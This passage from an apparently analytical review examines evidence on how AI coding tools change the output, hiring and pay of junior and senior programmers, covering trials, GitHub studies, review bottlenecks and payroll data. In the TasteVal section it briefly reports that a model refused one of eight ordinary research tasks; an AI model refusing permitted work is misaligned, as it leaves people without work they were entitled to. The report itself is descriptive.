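Newer and more junior developers gained more on every measure, but none of these differences is statistically significant. Even if Copilot had helped newer and longer-serving staff equally, chance would produce a gap as large as the one in pull requests about one time in five. Time at Microsoft is also a rough measure of experience, since a new recruit may have programmed elsewhere for twenty years.

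Newer developers were also more willing to use Copilot. About 82% of them had tried it by the end of the study, compared with 72% of longer-serving developers. Offering Copilot raised newer developers' pull requests by an estimated 15% and lowered those of longer-serving developers by 5%, a statistically significant difference. But these estimates reflect both how many developers used Copilot and how much it helped them, and longer-serving developers may since have become more willing to use it.

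Suppose a longer-serving developer used to finish twice as many pull requests as a newer one. If the longer-serving developer's output rose by 13% and the newer one's by 39%, that lead would fall from 100% to about 63%. The pay advantage need not shrink too, because juniors' extra pull requests often mean more reviewing for seniors, and pull request counts leave out that work.

The evidence on quality is mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a somewhat larger share of the work after developers adopted Copilot, while at Accenture the share of builds that compiled fell by 17%.

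Smaller trials from the same period also found larger gains for less experienced developers. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues randomly gave Copilot to about half of 95 developers, who finished a set task about 56% faster than the others. *Echoes of AI* (2025) describes a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank in which Copilot users completed Python exercises 42% faster, and people who knew Python less well benefited most. Speed gains on set exercises probably overstate those in ordinary work. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) reports a gain of about 21% in a trial inside a large company.

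### The slowdown that METR found, and its follow-up

Experienced programmers worked more slowly when they could use AI in a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The trial recruited 16 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and modify. They had worked on their projects for five years on average. The researchers took 246 real tasks from these projects and randomly chose whether the developer could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

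The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

This is compatible with the Microsoft pattern, because someone who has known a codebase for five years has less to gain from a tool that is new to it. But METR's trial included no beginners, so it can't show that newcomers to the same projects would have done better. Its most durable finding may be that people judge their own speed badly. About a year later, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Some of that may be real progress in the tools, but the trial is a good reason not to take the number literally.

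METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted over 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the following February that the returning developers now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR thinks that AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026 and that the trial understated the effect.

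The trial had trouble because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI, and one avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by declining.

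Developers can badly distort a trial's result by holding back some of their tasks. For example, a developer might have eight tasks that take five hours each without AI and two that take twenty hours each. AI saves 10% of the time on the short tasks and cuts the long ones to two hours each. All ten tasks take 80 hours without AI and 40 with it, a saving of 50%. If the developer submits only the eight short tasks, the trial will measure a saving of 10%.

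The original trial partly had the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes withholding important or daunting tasks and large, open-ended ones that were hard to specify in advance. The 19% slowdown was therefore measured on well-defined tasks in familiar projects, using early-2025 tools.

The follow-up provides little evidence about who gains most. Its participants had a median of ten years' experience, so it is hardly more informative about beginners than the original. The estimated gain was larger for returning developers than for new recruits, some of whom worked on smaller and less mature projects. One would expect the opposite if deep familiarity with a project made AI less useful, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance.

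### Why a trial can miss the effect on pay

These trials compared how much people who already had programming work produced. None measured wages or hiring. An employer whose juniors become 39% more productive might hire more of them or decide that it needs fewer, as Raymond and Dillon's estimates suggest happened at firms that adopted Copilot.

Changes in staffing complicate trials, but they are also a large part of what determines pay. Accenture ran another Copilot experiment but abandoned it after a layoff that affected 42% of the participants. Cui and colleagues left this experiment out of their main estimate because the data were poor. Including it would reduce the 26% gain to 21%.

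The trials were also short. The company experiments lasted two to eight months, which is long enough to count pull requests but not to find out which ones will cause trouble when someone changes the system three years later. If experienced programmers earn part of their pay by preventing such trouble, the results of a short trial will understate their value.

Meanwhile the tools kept changing. Microsoft's trial started in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the version in *Management Science* appeared in 2026, when developers could hand whole tasks to agents. Faster trials may not solve this problem, because METR expects trials to become more expensive as the same work takes relatively longer without AI.

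### Trials with non-programmers

The company trials' largest omission is people who could not have written the software without AI. Few experiments include them, and none with published results compares them with professional programmers on the same tasks using current agents.

Feldman and Anderson (2024) studied 67 non-programmers who used earlier code-writing models and found several obstacles, including difficulty describing technical matters. Agents have since become much better at handling vague requests, so the size of those obstacles has probably changed.

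*Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) reports a more recent experiment on which skills people need when they never look at the code. In it, 100 students in Zurich built small web applications by writing instructions to an AI system that hid the code. They had to copy one application, add a feature to another, and recreate a third with no familiar purpose, which they had to describe feature by feature. A grader scored each feature on a four-point scale from "not acceptable" to "exceeds expectations".

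The students averaged 45% of the maximum score, which is between "below expectations" and "meets expectations" if the four grades are evenly spaced. All had taken an introductory computer science course and had used language models for programming, so complete beginners would probably have scored lower.

Students who scored higher on a computer science test built better applications (a correlation of 0.39), as did students with stronger writing skills (0.29). Together the two scores accounted for about 21% of the variation in application quality. After Thorgeirsson and colleagues controlled for general reasoning ability, the link with computer science remained, but the link with writing became too weak to distinguish from chance.

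These students never saw any code, so they could not have used their computer science to read it. Their computer science may have helped them break a problem into parts or describe precisely what they wanted. If so, the education premium could fall less than Levy Yeyati and colleagues' model implies. But students who do well in computer science may also differ in ways that the reasoning test didn't measure, such as having the patience to try every button. The experiment also predates the agents of late 2026, which may not need such careful instructions.

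People can get a program working and still be poorly prepared to maintain it. In an online experiment, *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that coding agents made users more accurate on an initial task but left them with a worse understanding of the code. When users had to extend the code, they were no more accurate than without agents, yet they preferred working with the agents.

It is harder to establish whether non-programmers can recognise bad code. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 people who made software by prompting AI, and found that non-coders, novices and professional developers had broadly similar opinions of the software's quality. All three groups may have been getting equally good code, but the paper concludes that although more people can now make software, the expertise to evaluate it has not spread to the same extent.

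Non-programmers could easily miss security flaws, and the Zurich experiment would not have caught them because the grader scored the features of small demonstration applications. Outside the laboratory, *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities in 200 publicly available online applications, an average of about six each. Without a matching set of applications written by professionals, that number doesn't show how much worse non-specialists do.

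Other experiments judge what people contribute by comparing people who work with an agent to an agent working alone. In *VibeJam* (2026), 13 students working with a coding agent made 22 websites that were better than those the agents made by themselves, but the sample is very small. Conlon (2026), in *Production with and by AI*, registered a larger experiment in which about 300 people design web games with an agent. Other participants then say how much they would pay to play these games and games the AI designed alone. Conlon had not posted results as of the registration's last update in August.

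### The trial that comes closest

Anthropic reports that its usage records suggest people in other occupations succeed at coding tasks almost as often as software engineers do. But users choose their own tasks, and an accountant's may be easier. Bennett and colleagues at Stanford have run a trial that avoids this problem by giving everyone the same work. Their registration, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (2026), covers 6,806 employees of a large Indian IT services company: 2,556 non-coders from departments such as sales and marketing, 2,713 developers, and 1,537 "experts" on the company's leadership and technical-authority track.

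On one day in August 2026, participants had seven hours to attempt 14 programming tasks. The tasks involved adding features to an internal application whose code had never been online, so neither the people nor the AI could have seen it before. Participants were randomly assigned either a weaker version of Copilot, limited to Anthropic's small Haiku model, or a stronger one that also included the larger Sonnet and Opus models. A fifth of the developers and experts got no AI. Scores were based on tests that participants couldn't see.

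The researchers presented half of the tasks as exact specifications and the other half as transcripts of interviews with a colleague who explained informally what was needed. Both versions contained all the necessary information, so the comparison should show how much of a programmer's advantage comes from turning an informal request into precise requirements, a skill close to the one Davis and others expect to remain scarce.

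Bennett and colleagues predict that people with more coding knowledge and longer careers will benefit more from AI, the opposite of the pattern at Microsoft. They had not posted results in the registry.

Experts could gain more points from AI than developers do, as predicted, while their relative lead shrinks. Suppose AI raises experts' average score from 50% to 80% and developers' from 40% to 65%. Experts gain 30 points and developers gain 25, but the experts' average goes from 25% higher than the developers' to 23% higher. The researchers also removed tasks that the strongest model solved at its first attempt from the written specification. A person has more to add on the remaining tasks, so the trial may make human skill look more valuable than it is in routine work.

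The researchers are also measuring how the AI models score on their own, and the non-coders' scores will be most informative when compared with those results. If non-coders with the stronger AI come close to developers and clearly beat the AI alone, they are contributing something that an employer might pay for. If they only match the AI, anyone could have got the same result by pasting the task into it, and the more immediate competition for programmers would come from the AI itself.

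### AI against experts at choosing experiments

The case for a growing experience premium assumes that judgment stays scarce as code becomes cheap to produce. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one kind of judgment in AI research separately from coding. A person or an AI model acted as the researcher, choosing an experiment, drawing conclusions from the results, and using them to choose the next one. The same coding agent wrote the code and ran the experiments in every case.

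Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts for eight tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model, with at least two experts for each task. Each attempt had a budget of 40 hours on one AI chip. The researchers measured how much computing time a model needed to match the best human result on each task. If the expert reached a score in 40 hours and the model reached it in 20, the model was twice as efficient.

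Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which is equivalent to matching an expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The interval is wide because results differed greatly between the eight tasks, one of which Opus 5.5 refused to do. Models were far behind experts until recently. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, scored 0.07 on the same scale, and the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

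The quality of the final results has improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months relative to the experts. The experts were also better at telling a real improvement from a lucky one. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored gains smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, seldom repeated an experiment to check. None of the submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified, from either models or experts, contained a component new to the research literature.

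These tasks gave the researcher a reliable score after every experiment, which much real work does not. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the older Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts always had the scores, so nobody knows how much their efficiency would have fallen without them.

The closest equivalent in ordinary software work is probably debugging. An engineer forms a theory, chooses a test that could rule it out, and soon learns whether the theory was right. TasteVal is a reason to doubt that this part of a senior programmer's judgment will stay scarce for long. It is much weaker evidence about deciding which client requests to refuse, because nobody scores those decisions and their consequences may take a year to appear. Jaffe and Sherburn also didn't measure judgment about which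 problems are worth solving.

The researchers also did not let the experts use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Senior programmers can normally use AI, and their pay depends on what they add to it. The most useful test of the experience premium would be to give Opus 5.5 to both beginners and experts and check whether the experts still got better results.

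## What seniors, juniors and non-specialists produce in real use

Records of everyday work cover many more programmers than the trials do, and over longer periods. But the people in them chose when and how much to use AI, so differences between heavy and light users may have other causes.

### Early tools on GitHub

Daniotti et al. (2026), writing in *Science*, estimate that by the end of 2024 AI was writing about 29% of new Python functions (self-contained blocks of code) in US contributions to open-source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The share was around 5% in 2022, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*.

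GitHub does not record which code came from AI, so Daniotti et al. trained a classifier to recognise it. Their examples of human code were mostly functions from 2018, before capable code-writing models existed. To get AI versions, they had one language model describe each human function in English and a second write a new function from that description. The two versions did much the same job, so the classifier had to tell them apart by how they were written. Given one human and one AI function, it rates the AI function as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time. Daniotti et al. applied the classifier to 5 million functions from about 160,000 developers in six countries.

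They then compared each US developer's output in different quarters. An increase in AI-written code from none to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits. The whole increase came from experienced developers, whose commits rose by 6.2%. Early-career developers showed no statistically significant change, even though people who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for those with the longest history on the site.

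An earlier version of the study, *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025), also found that newcomers used AI more, and suggested that this would narrow the productivity gap between juniors and seniors if nothing else changed. The published version measured the two groups' gains separately and suggested the opposite. Surveys in which juniors report using AI more are therefore weak evidence that they benefit more.

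The effect on the gap is small, though. If a senior used to make twice as many commits as a junior, a 6.2% gain for the senior alone would raise her lead from 100% to 112%. The result also conflicts with the Microsoft trial, in which newer and more junior staff seemed to gain more from Copilot. One possible reason is that Microsoft's juniors had colleagues reviewing their code, whereas a beginner working alone on an open-source project has to find the AI's mistakes herself. Daniotti et al. think experienced developers find such mistakes faster. The trial is better evidence of cause and effect than the GitHub data because Microsoft assigned access to Copilot at random. The GitHub data also end before coding agents became common.

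### Much more code, a few more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang's study of over 100,000 GitHub developers does cover agents. The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Autocomplete raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the gain to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

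The gains shrink on the way from code to finished software. With all three kinds of tool, a developer's weekly output changed as follows:

| Measure of output | Multiple of output before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Agents tend to write longer code than people, so the first number exaggerates the gain. The last number is closest to something a customer might pay for, but it rests on a minority of developers, because most had published no release in the weeks before they adopted AI. Some of the increase may also have little to do with AI. Developers who started using Docker, a popular tool without AI, then made 23% more commits, perhaps because people try new tools when they are about to be busy.

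Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of the work combines the output of the stage before it with human effort, such as reviewing and testing. They estimate that human effort has a weight of 0.25 at each stage. With that weight and their elasticity of substitution of 0.25, even unlimited output from one stage would multiply the output of the next by at most

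0.25^(−1/3) ≈ 1.59,

a gain of 59%, if people put in no more effort. These estimates come from autocomplete, which only helps with writing code. Agents raised the number of pull requests by more than the model predicts, presumably because they can also do some of the later work. The limit therefore depends on what people still have to do themselves, and that has been shrinking.

The least active developers had the largest percentage gains. Working alongside an agent raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter and by 62% in the most active. The least active quarter started from an average of 0.4 commits a week and gained roughly one, while the most active started from 20.7 and gained roughly thirteen. The ratio between the groups' commit rates halved, but the absolute gap grew. Neither percentage is good evidence about seniority, because the study did not cover employers' private projects,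 where an engineer with twenty years' experience may do nearly all her work.

### A company that doubled its output

Private company data give a better view of seniority. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, reaching the target in the tenth month.

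AI may not have caused all of that increase. He et al. compared developers who used AI with colleagues who did not in the same month, and attribute a gain of about 46% to each developer's own use. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once, and the researchers could not tell how much of it came from AI.

The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Features and bug fixes also increased faster than pull requests as a whole. Neither fact shows how useful the added code was.

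Adopting AI raised output at every level of seniority:

| Level | Developers | Estimated gain in pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Individual contributor (the most junior tier) | 163 | 27% |
| Senior | 110 | 42% |
| Staff | 55 | 39% |
| Principal | 16 | 38% |
| Management | 42 | 86% |

The estimated gains tend to be larger for seniors, but the differences between the four engineering levels are not statistically significant. The results are mainly evidence that the gains were broadly similar, which doesn't fit the Microsoft trial or the GitHub study especially well. Managers gained most, probably because many had been writing little code and could now contribute some.

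The age of the code mattered more than the programmer's seniority. Output rose by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. If senior engineers are worth their pay mainly because they understand old systems, AI had not yet taken over much of that work at this company. However, the newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference.

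He and colleagues found that a developer's gains started at about 12% on adoption and grew with accumulated use of AI. Demirer and colleagues found that gains among early users of Anthropic's Claude Code rose sharply after the release of a better model, Opus 4.5, and attributed most of the growth to improved models. If people need months of practice to get the most from AI, that practice is a new kind of experience that employers may pay for, although a junior can acquire it as fast as a senior. If better models bring the gains by themselves, everyone gets them on the day of release. The company's data can't separate the two explanations, because productive developers also accumulate use faster and few people were still working without AI by 2026.

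The two studies, like the trials, didn't measure pay, so they can't show whether programmers or their employers kept the gain. In April 2026 the company spent an average of $856 per developer on Claude Code. At that rate, the tool would cost about $10,300 per developer a year, less than a tenth of the median US developer's wage.

### Who checks the extra code

Someone has to review all these pull requests, and reviewing is usually the more experienced programmer's job. The total number at He and colleagues' company rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, because there were more developers as well as more output from each. The number of people reviewing rose only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests before the target, that works out as follows:

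| | Early 2025 | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

The number of pull requests that no person reviewed increased ninefold. Reviews with a comment rose by two-thirds, but the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer did only slightly more of this careful work on average. The median stayed at about three such reviews a month. The company made up for the missing human reviews with AI reviewers, which covered 84% of pull requests by the end, up from 19%.

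He and colleagues conclude that human attention and judgment have become the bottleneck. That would seem to favour experienced programmers, but a bottleneck raises pay only if the employer needs more attention and judgment, and this company mostly found a way to use less of them per pull request. This doesn't seem to have hurt the company so far. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features.

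Those are crude measures, as He and colleagues acknowledge, and they miss problems that take longer to appear. If there are many such problems, the company will need more experienced people to deal with them. He and colleagues cite a study by Xu, Medappa and others in which AI-assisted programming made experienced developers less productive by adding to their maintenance work.

Light review is also common in open-source projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review, and that AI agents wrote 72% of the review comments on the rest. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests produced jointly by people and AI had received no comment or review from anyone else. Projects accepted such work faster and with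 less scrutiny when it came from people with little previous involvement than when it came from core members. One would expect the reverse if maintainers were using their judgment where it was most needed.

### Code as proof of ability

A portfolio of good code once helped beginners get hired. Ye (2025), in *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI*, argues that AI has made portfolios less useful because employers can no longer tell how much of the code reflects the applicant's own skill.

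Ye studied developers working on the open-source projects of US public companies before and after GitHub launched Copilot in June 2022. Language models were trained on far more code in some programming languages than in others, so Copilot was more helpful to developers who used those languages. Ye compared the quarter of developers whose languages benefited most with the rest. "Senior" here means having been on GitHub longer than the median developer in the sample. The average time on GitHub was over seven years, so many of Ye's juniors were not beginners.

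Seniors in the group that Copilot helped most increased their coding by about 9% more than juniors did, while juniors turned to more original projects. New projects from highly exposed teams made up only of juniors were worth about 14% more, judging by how the company's share price moved on release. Each senior added to a team of five reduced that gain by about 12 percentage points. A share price is a noisy way to value one open-source project, so the direction of these results is more believable than their size.

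The better evidence for Ye's explanation comes from job moves. Juniors with high exposure to AI became 1.44 percentage points more likely to change employer in a given quarter. Among those who moved, people with more innovative work tended to get more senior jobs, and those who had mainly written code tended to get more junior ones. Ye found no such pattern in moves within a company, where managers already know how good someone is, and no effect for seniors, who have long track records. If employers had simply started to value ideas above coding, internal promotions would probably show some of the same pattern.

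Suppose half of junior applicants are worth $100,000 a year to an employer and half are worth $60,000. If employers can tell which is which from their code, they can pay each applicant accordingly. If they can't, they will offer everyone about $80,000. Average pay is the same either way, so the experience premium need not change. But suppose a junior costs at least $85,000 to employ, including training. Employers will then hire only the better half if they can identify them, and nobody if they can't. If code no longer reveals ability, junior hiring could therefore fall even if juniors are as capable as before.

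Some parts of a public track record may be holding up better. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) measured success by how many other software packages came to depend on a person's work. Some people repeatedly produced more widely used packages than others, and the importance of this lasting difference did not clearly change after ChatGPT's release. The estimated change was 0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.23, so a moderate change in either direction is possible. It makes sense that AI would affect this signal less, because other people must choose to rely on an applicant's code, even if AI can generate it in an afternoon. Beginners have had little time to earn that reliance, which again favours people with experience.

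### How much software non-specialists make

There is no reliable count of non-specialists who make software with AI. Lovable, a Swedish company whose product builds applications from plain-language descriptions, claimed nearly 8 million users in November 2025. Its American competitor Replit claimed more than 40 million that year. Both figures include people who signed up and never came back, and many students and professional programmers used Replit long before it offered an AI agent.

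App stores provide more independent numbers. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates that Apple's App Store gained about 600,000 new apps in 2025, 30% more than the year before, and about 560,000 in the first half of 2026 (Sellers, 2026, *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%*). New apps doubled in those six months, but downloads grew by only 2% (Mendes, 2026, *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*). Apple has reported over 1,000 submissions an hour (Burkhardt, 2026, *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood*). That would be about 720,000 a month, but the App Store was gaining only about 93,000 new apps a month, so most submissions must be updates or apps that never appeared.

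None of these counts separates apps made by non-specialists from those made by software companies. Demirer and colleagues' data do show how many go almost unused. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. For extensions to Google's Chrome browser, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%. The number of apps that find some users may still be growing. If releases doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, a third more apps would reach ten ratings. But with total usage flat, the successful apps would share the same amount of attention.

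App store figures also exclude most of what non-specialists make. Lovable claimed in November 2025 that people were building 100,000 new products a day with its tool, or about 3 million a month. Even if nine-tenths were abandoned experiments, the rest would be several times the roughly 50,000 apps the App Store gained each month that year. Most of the Lovable products are probably websites and small tools for one person or office.

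Tools that staff build for their own company's use are even harder to count. Demirer and colleagues leave out internal software, and they exclude Lovable and Replit because those products mainly target non-developers. The 86% gain among managers in He and colleagues' study hints that people outside full-time programming jobs are producing more, but managers at a software company are not typical office workers.

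### Whether it lasts and who repairs it

Security faults are the best-documented weakness of this software. In 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked for Replit, scanned 1,645 applications made with Lovable and found that 170 of them let outsiders read users' personal information. Replit competes with Lovable, but the fault was real. Nobody had set the rules on who could read the database. Someone who has never built a database may not know that such rules exist, and the application looks the same without them. Professionals make this mistake too, but the scan doesn't show how often.

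There is much less evidence on how long non-specialists' software stays in use. In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) found that agent-written code in GitHub projects was later changed more than human-written code. That could mean the code needed more repair or the projects were developing quickly. Most of those projects had programmers looking after them. A sales manager may leave her tool unchanged until it stops working, and then she may ask an agent to build another.

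Some people hire professionals to repair their vibe-coded software. The technology site 404 Media reported in September 2025 on freelance programmers who specialise in this work, but the report doesn't show what share of applications need it. The jobs probably suit experienced programmers best, since the owner often can't explain how the code works and nobody else has read it. Better agents could reduce this demand too, because they can also read unfamiliar code and look for faults.

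### Which of this software competes with programmers

A non-specialist's program takes work from a programmer only if someone would otherwise have paid for it. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist with no programming training, used AI to make an app that looks at a photo of his fridge and suggests what to pack for his son's lunch. He would hardly have hired a developer for that, so no programmer lost work. But if a physiotherapy clinic is about to pay a freelancer $10,000 for a booking system and the office manager builds one with an AI agent instead, the freelancer loses $10,000 of work. If the clinic later pays another programmer $3,000 to fix a security fault, programmers as a group have lost $7,000, and some of the remaining money has probably moved from a less experienced programmer to a more experienced one.

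A usage record would count the lunch app and the booking system as one program each, even though only one of them avoided a payment, because platforms don't record avoided payments. Malo and colleagues cite the survey of passed-up software purchases, which shows that some replacement occurs, although an organisation's own programmers may have built the substitutes.

The effect on programmers' earnings depends on what share of non-specialists' products replace paid work, which is unknown. By a rough calculation, about 1.7 million US software developers at the median wage earn some $230 billion a year. To remove 1% of that, non-specialists would have to replace about 230,000 projects worth $10,000 each. Lovable's claimed rate is about 36 million new products a year, though its users are all over the world. If one in 150 of those products replaced a $10,000 project for an American programmer,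 Lovable alone would account for the 1%. If one in 10,000 did, the loss would be under 0.02%, too small to notice in anyone's pay. Both shares seem possible. Developers' total earnings could also grow if some of the software that nobody would have paid for becomes useful enough that its owner hires a programmer to extend it.

As in the relative-wage equation, the effect on the experience premium depends on whether non-specialists compete mainly with juniors or with seniors. Beginners will probably lose work first, because small websites, forms and reports are often a freelancer's or junior's first paid jobs and are also the easiest for a non-specialist to take over.

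## What hiring and employment records show

If AI agents and non-specialists take over beginners' work first, employers should already be hiring fewer beginners. US payroll records and job advertisements suggest they are, but estimates of the size, timing and cause of the fall vary.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from the payroll records of ADP, the largest US payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of firms in those records from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure. The most exposed group includes software developers, accountants and customer service staff.

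Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22–25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore at

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

of the level it would have reached by keeping pace with the others, a shortfall of 19%. About half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

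The 19% is not a figure for programmers, though people often quote it in arguments about them. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard, which uses the same payroll source, showed in July 2026 that developer employment had fallen a lot at ages 22–25, fallen modestly in the next-youngest groups, and grown at older ages. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) cites a figure from Stanford's AI Index that employment among developers aged 22–25 fell nearly 20% from 2024.

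Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. Young workers left their jobs less often than before in both the most and the least exposed occupations, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed. Juniors who already had jobs were therefore fairly safe, and the people who lost out were those looking for their first job.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. Anthropic classifies some conversations as automation, in which the user hands over a task, and others as collaboration, in which the user learns, checks or refines something. Occupations one standard deviation higher on automation had about 10% lower employment growth among workers aged 22–25 and about 4% lower among those aged 26–30, with little difference for older workers. In occupations where people used Claude more collaboratively, employment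 of workers in their forties grew slightly faster.

This is the study's most direct evidence that AI is involved. But the classification describes how people converse with Claude and doesn't measure the effect on jobs. A junior programmer who pastes in an error message, tries Claude's fix and returns with the next error counts as automating, even if working this way is how she keeps her job.

The payroll records also give some support to Davis's argument about codified and practice-based knowledge. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on practice-based knowledge. After the researchers adjusted for how many workers in each occupation had degrees, only the result for experienced workers remained statistically significant.

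### Pay in the same records

Base pay changed far less than employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay growth by age or AI exposure. To check whether changes in the mix of workers affected this result, they looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new hires. Among those who stayed, inflation-adjusted pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was not limited to young workers. Starting pay had no obvious relation to exposure among young new hires, but it rose modestly faster in exposed jobs among older ones.

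Software developers were a slight exception. After ChatGPT's release, pay for those aged 22–25 grew somewhat faster than pay for older developers, although the gap had narrowed by 2026. Taken literally, this means that the experience premium shrank a little while young developers were losing jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that firms may have mainly cut hiring of lower-paid engineers, which would raise the average pay of those still employed, or that fewer young people were available.

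These figures leave out bonuses and company stock. If employers gave senior engineers bigger stock grants instead of raises, the experience premium could have grown without showing up in base pay.

### How far to trust the 19%

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. They tested several other explanations by comparing occupations similar in some other respect. The table shows how employment of workers aged 22–25 changed in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

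| What the comparison allows for | Relative change in employment | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18% | −25% to −11% |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18% | −26% to −10% |
| Remote work | −15% | −24% to −6% |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9% | −20% to +1% |
| All three | −8% | −19% to +3% |

Adjusting for education changes the estimate most. Education is hard to separate from AI exposure because no more than 35% of workers have degrees in any of the least exposed occupations. If AI mainly replaces what people learn at college, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. But if graduates' prospects worsened for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller, adjusted estimate is better.

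Most programmers are graduates, so the most relevant comparison is with other graduate occupations. In occupations where at least 70% of workers have degrees, employment declined overall, and AI exposure made less difference than it did across all occupations. Young programmers' difficulties may therefore partly reflect a weaker job market for young graduates in general.

The gap also began to change before ChatGPT. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then lost that gain by November 2022. Their relative employment has since fallen by roughly another 17 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues rightly argue that a simple return to normal would have stopped at the old level. But the earlier decline averaged about five points a year and the later one slightly less, so these rough averages don't suggest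 that the fall sped up after ChatGPT.

The pattern is also much weaker in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13% in the payroll records but only 2% in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources differ mostly in education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, where many programmers work, the gap was 23% in the payroll records and 21% in the survey. The 19% may therefore be too high for the whole economy but not for these industries.

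Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates as a whole in June to August 2026, relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The result held when they included people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job. However, unemployment figures may not reflect a decline in programming jobs, because a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed.

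### Fewer junior vacancies, and a higher bar

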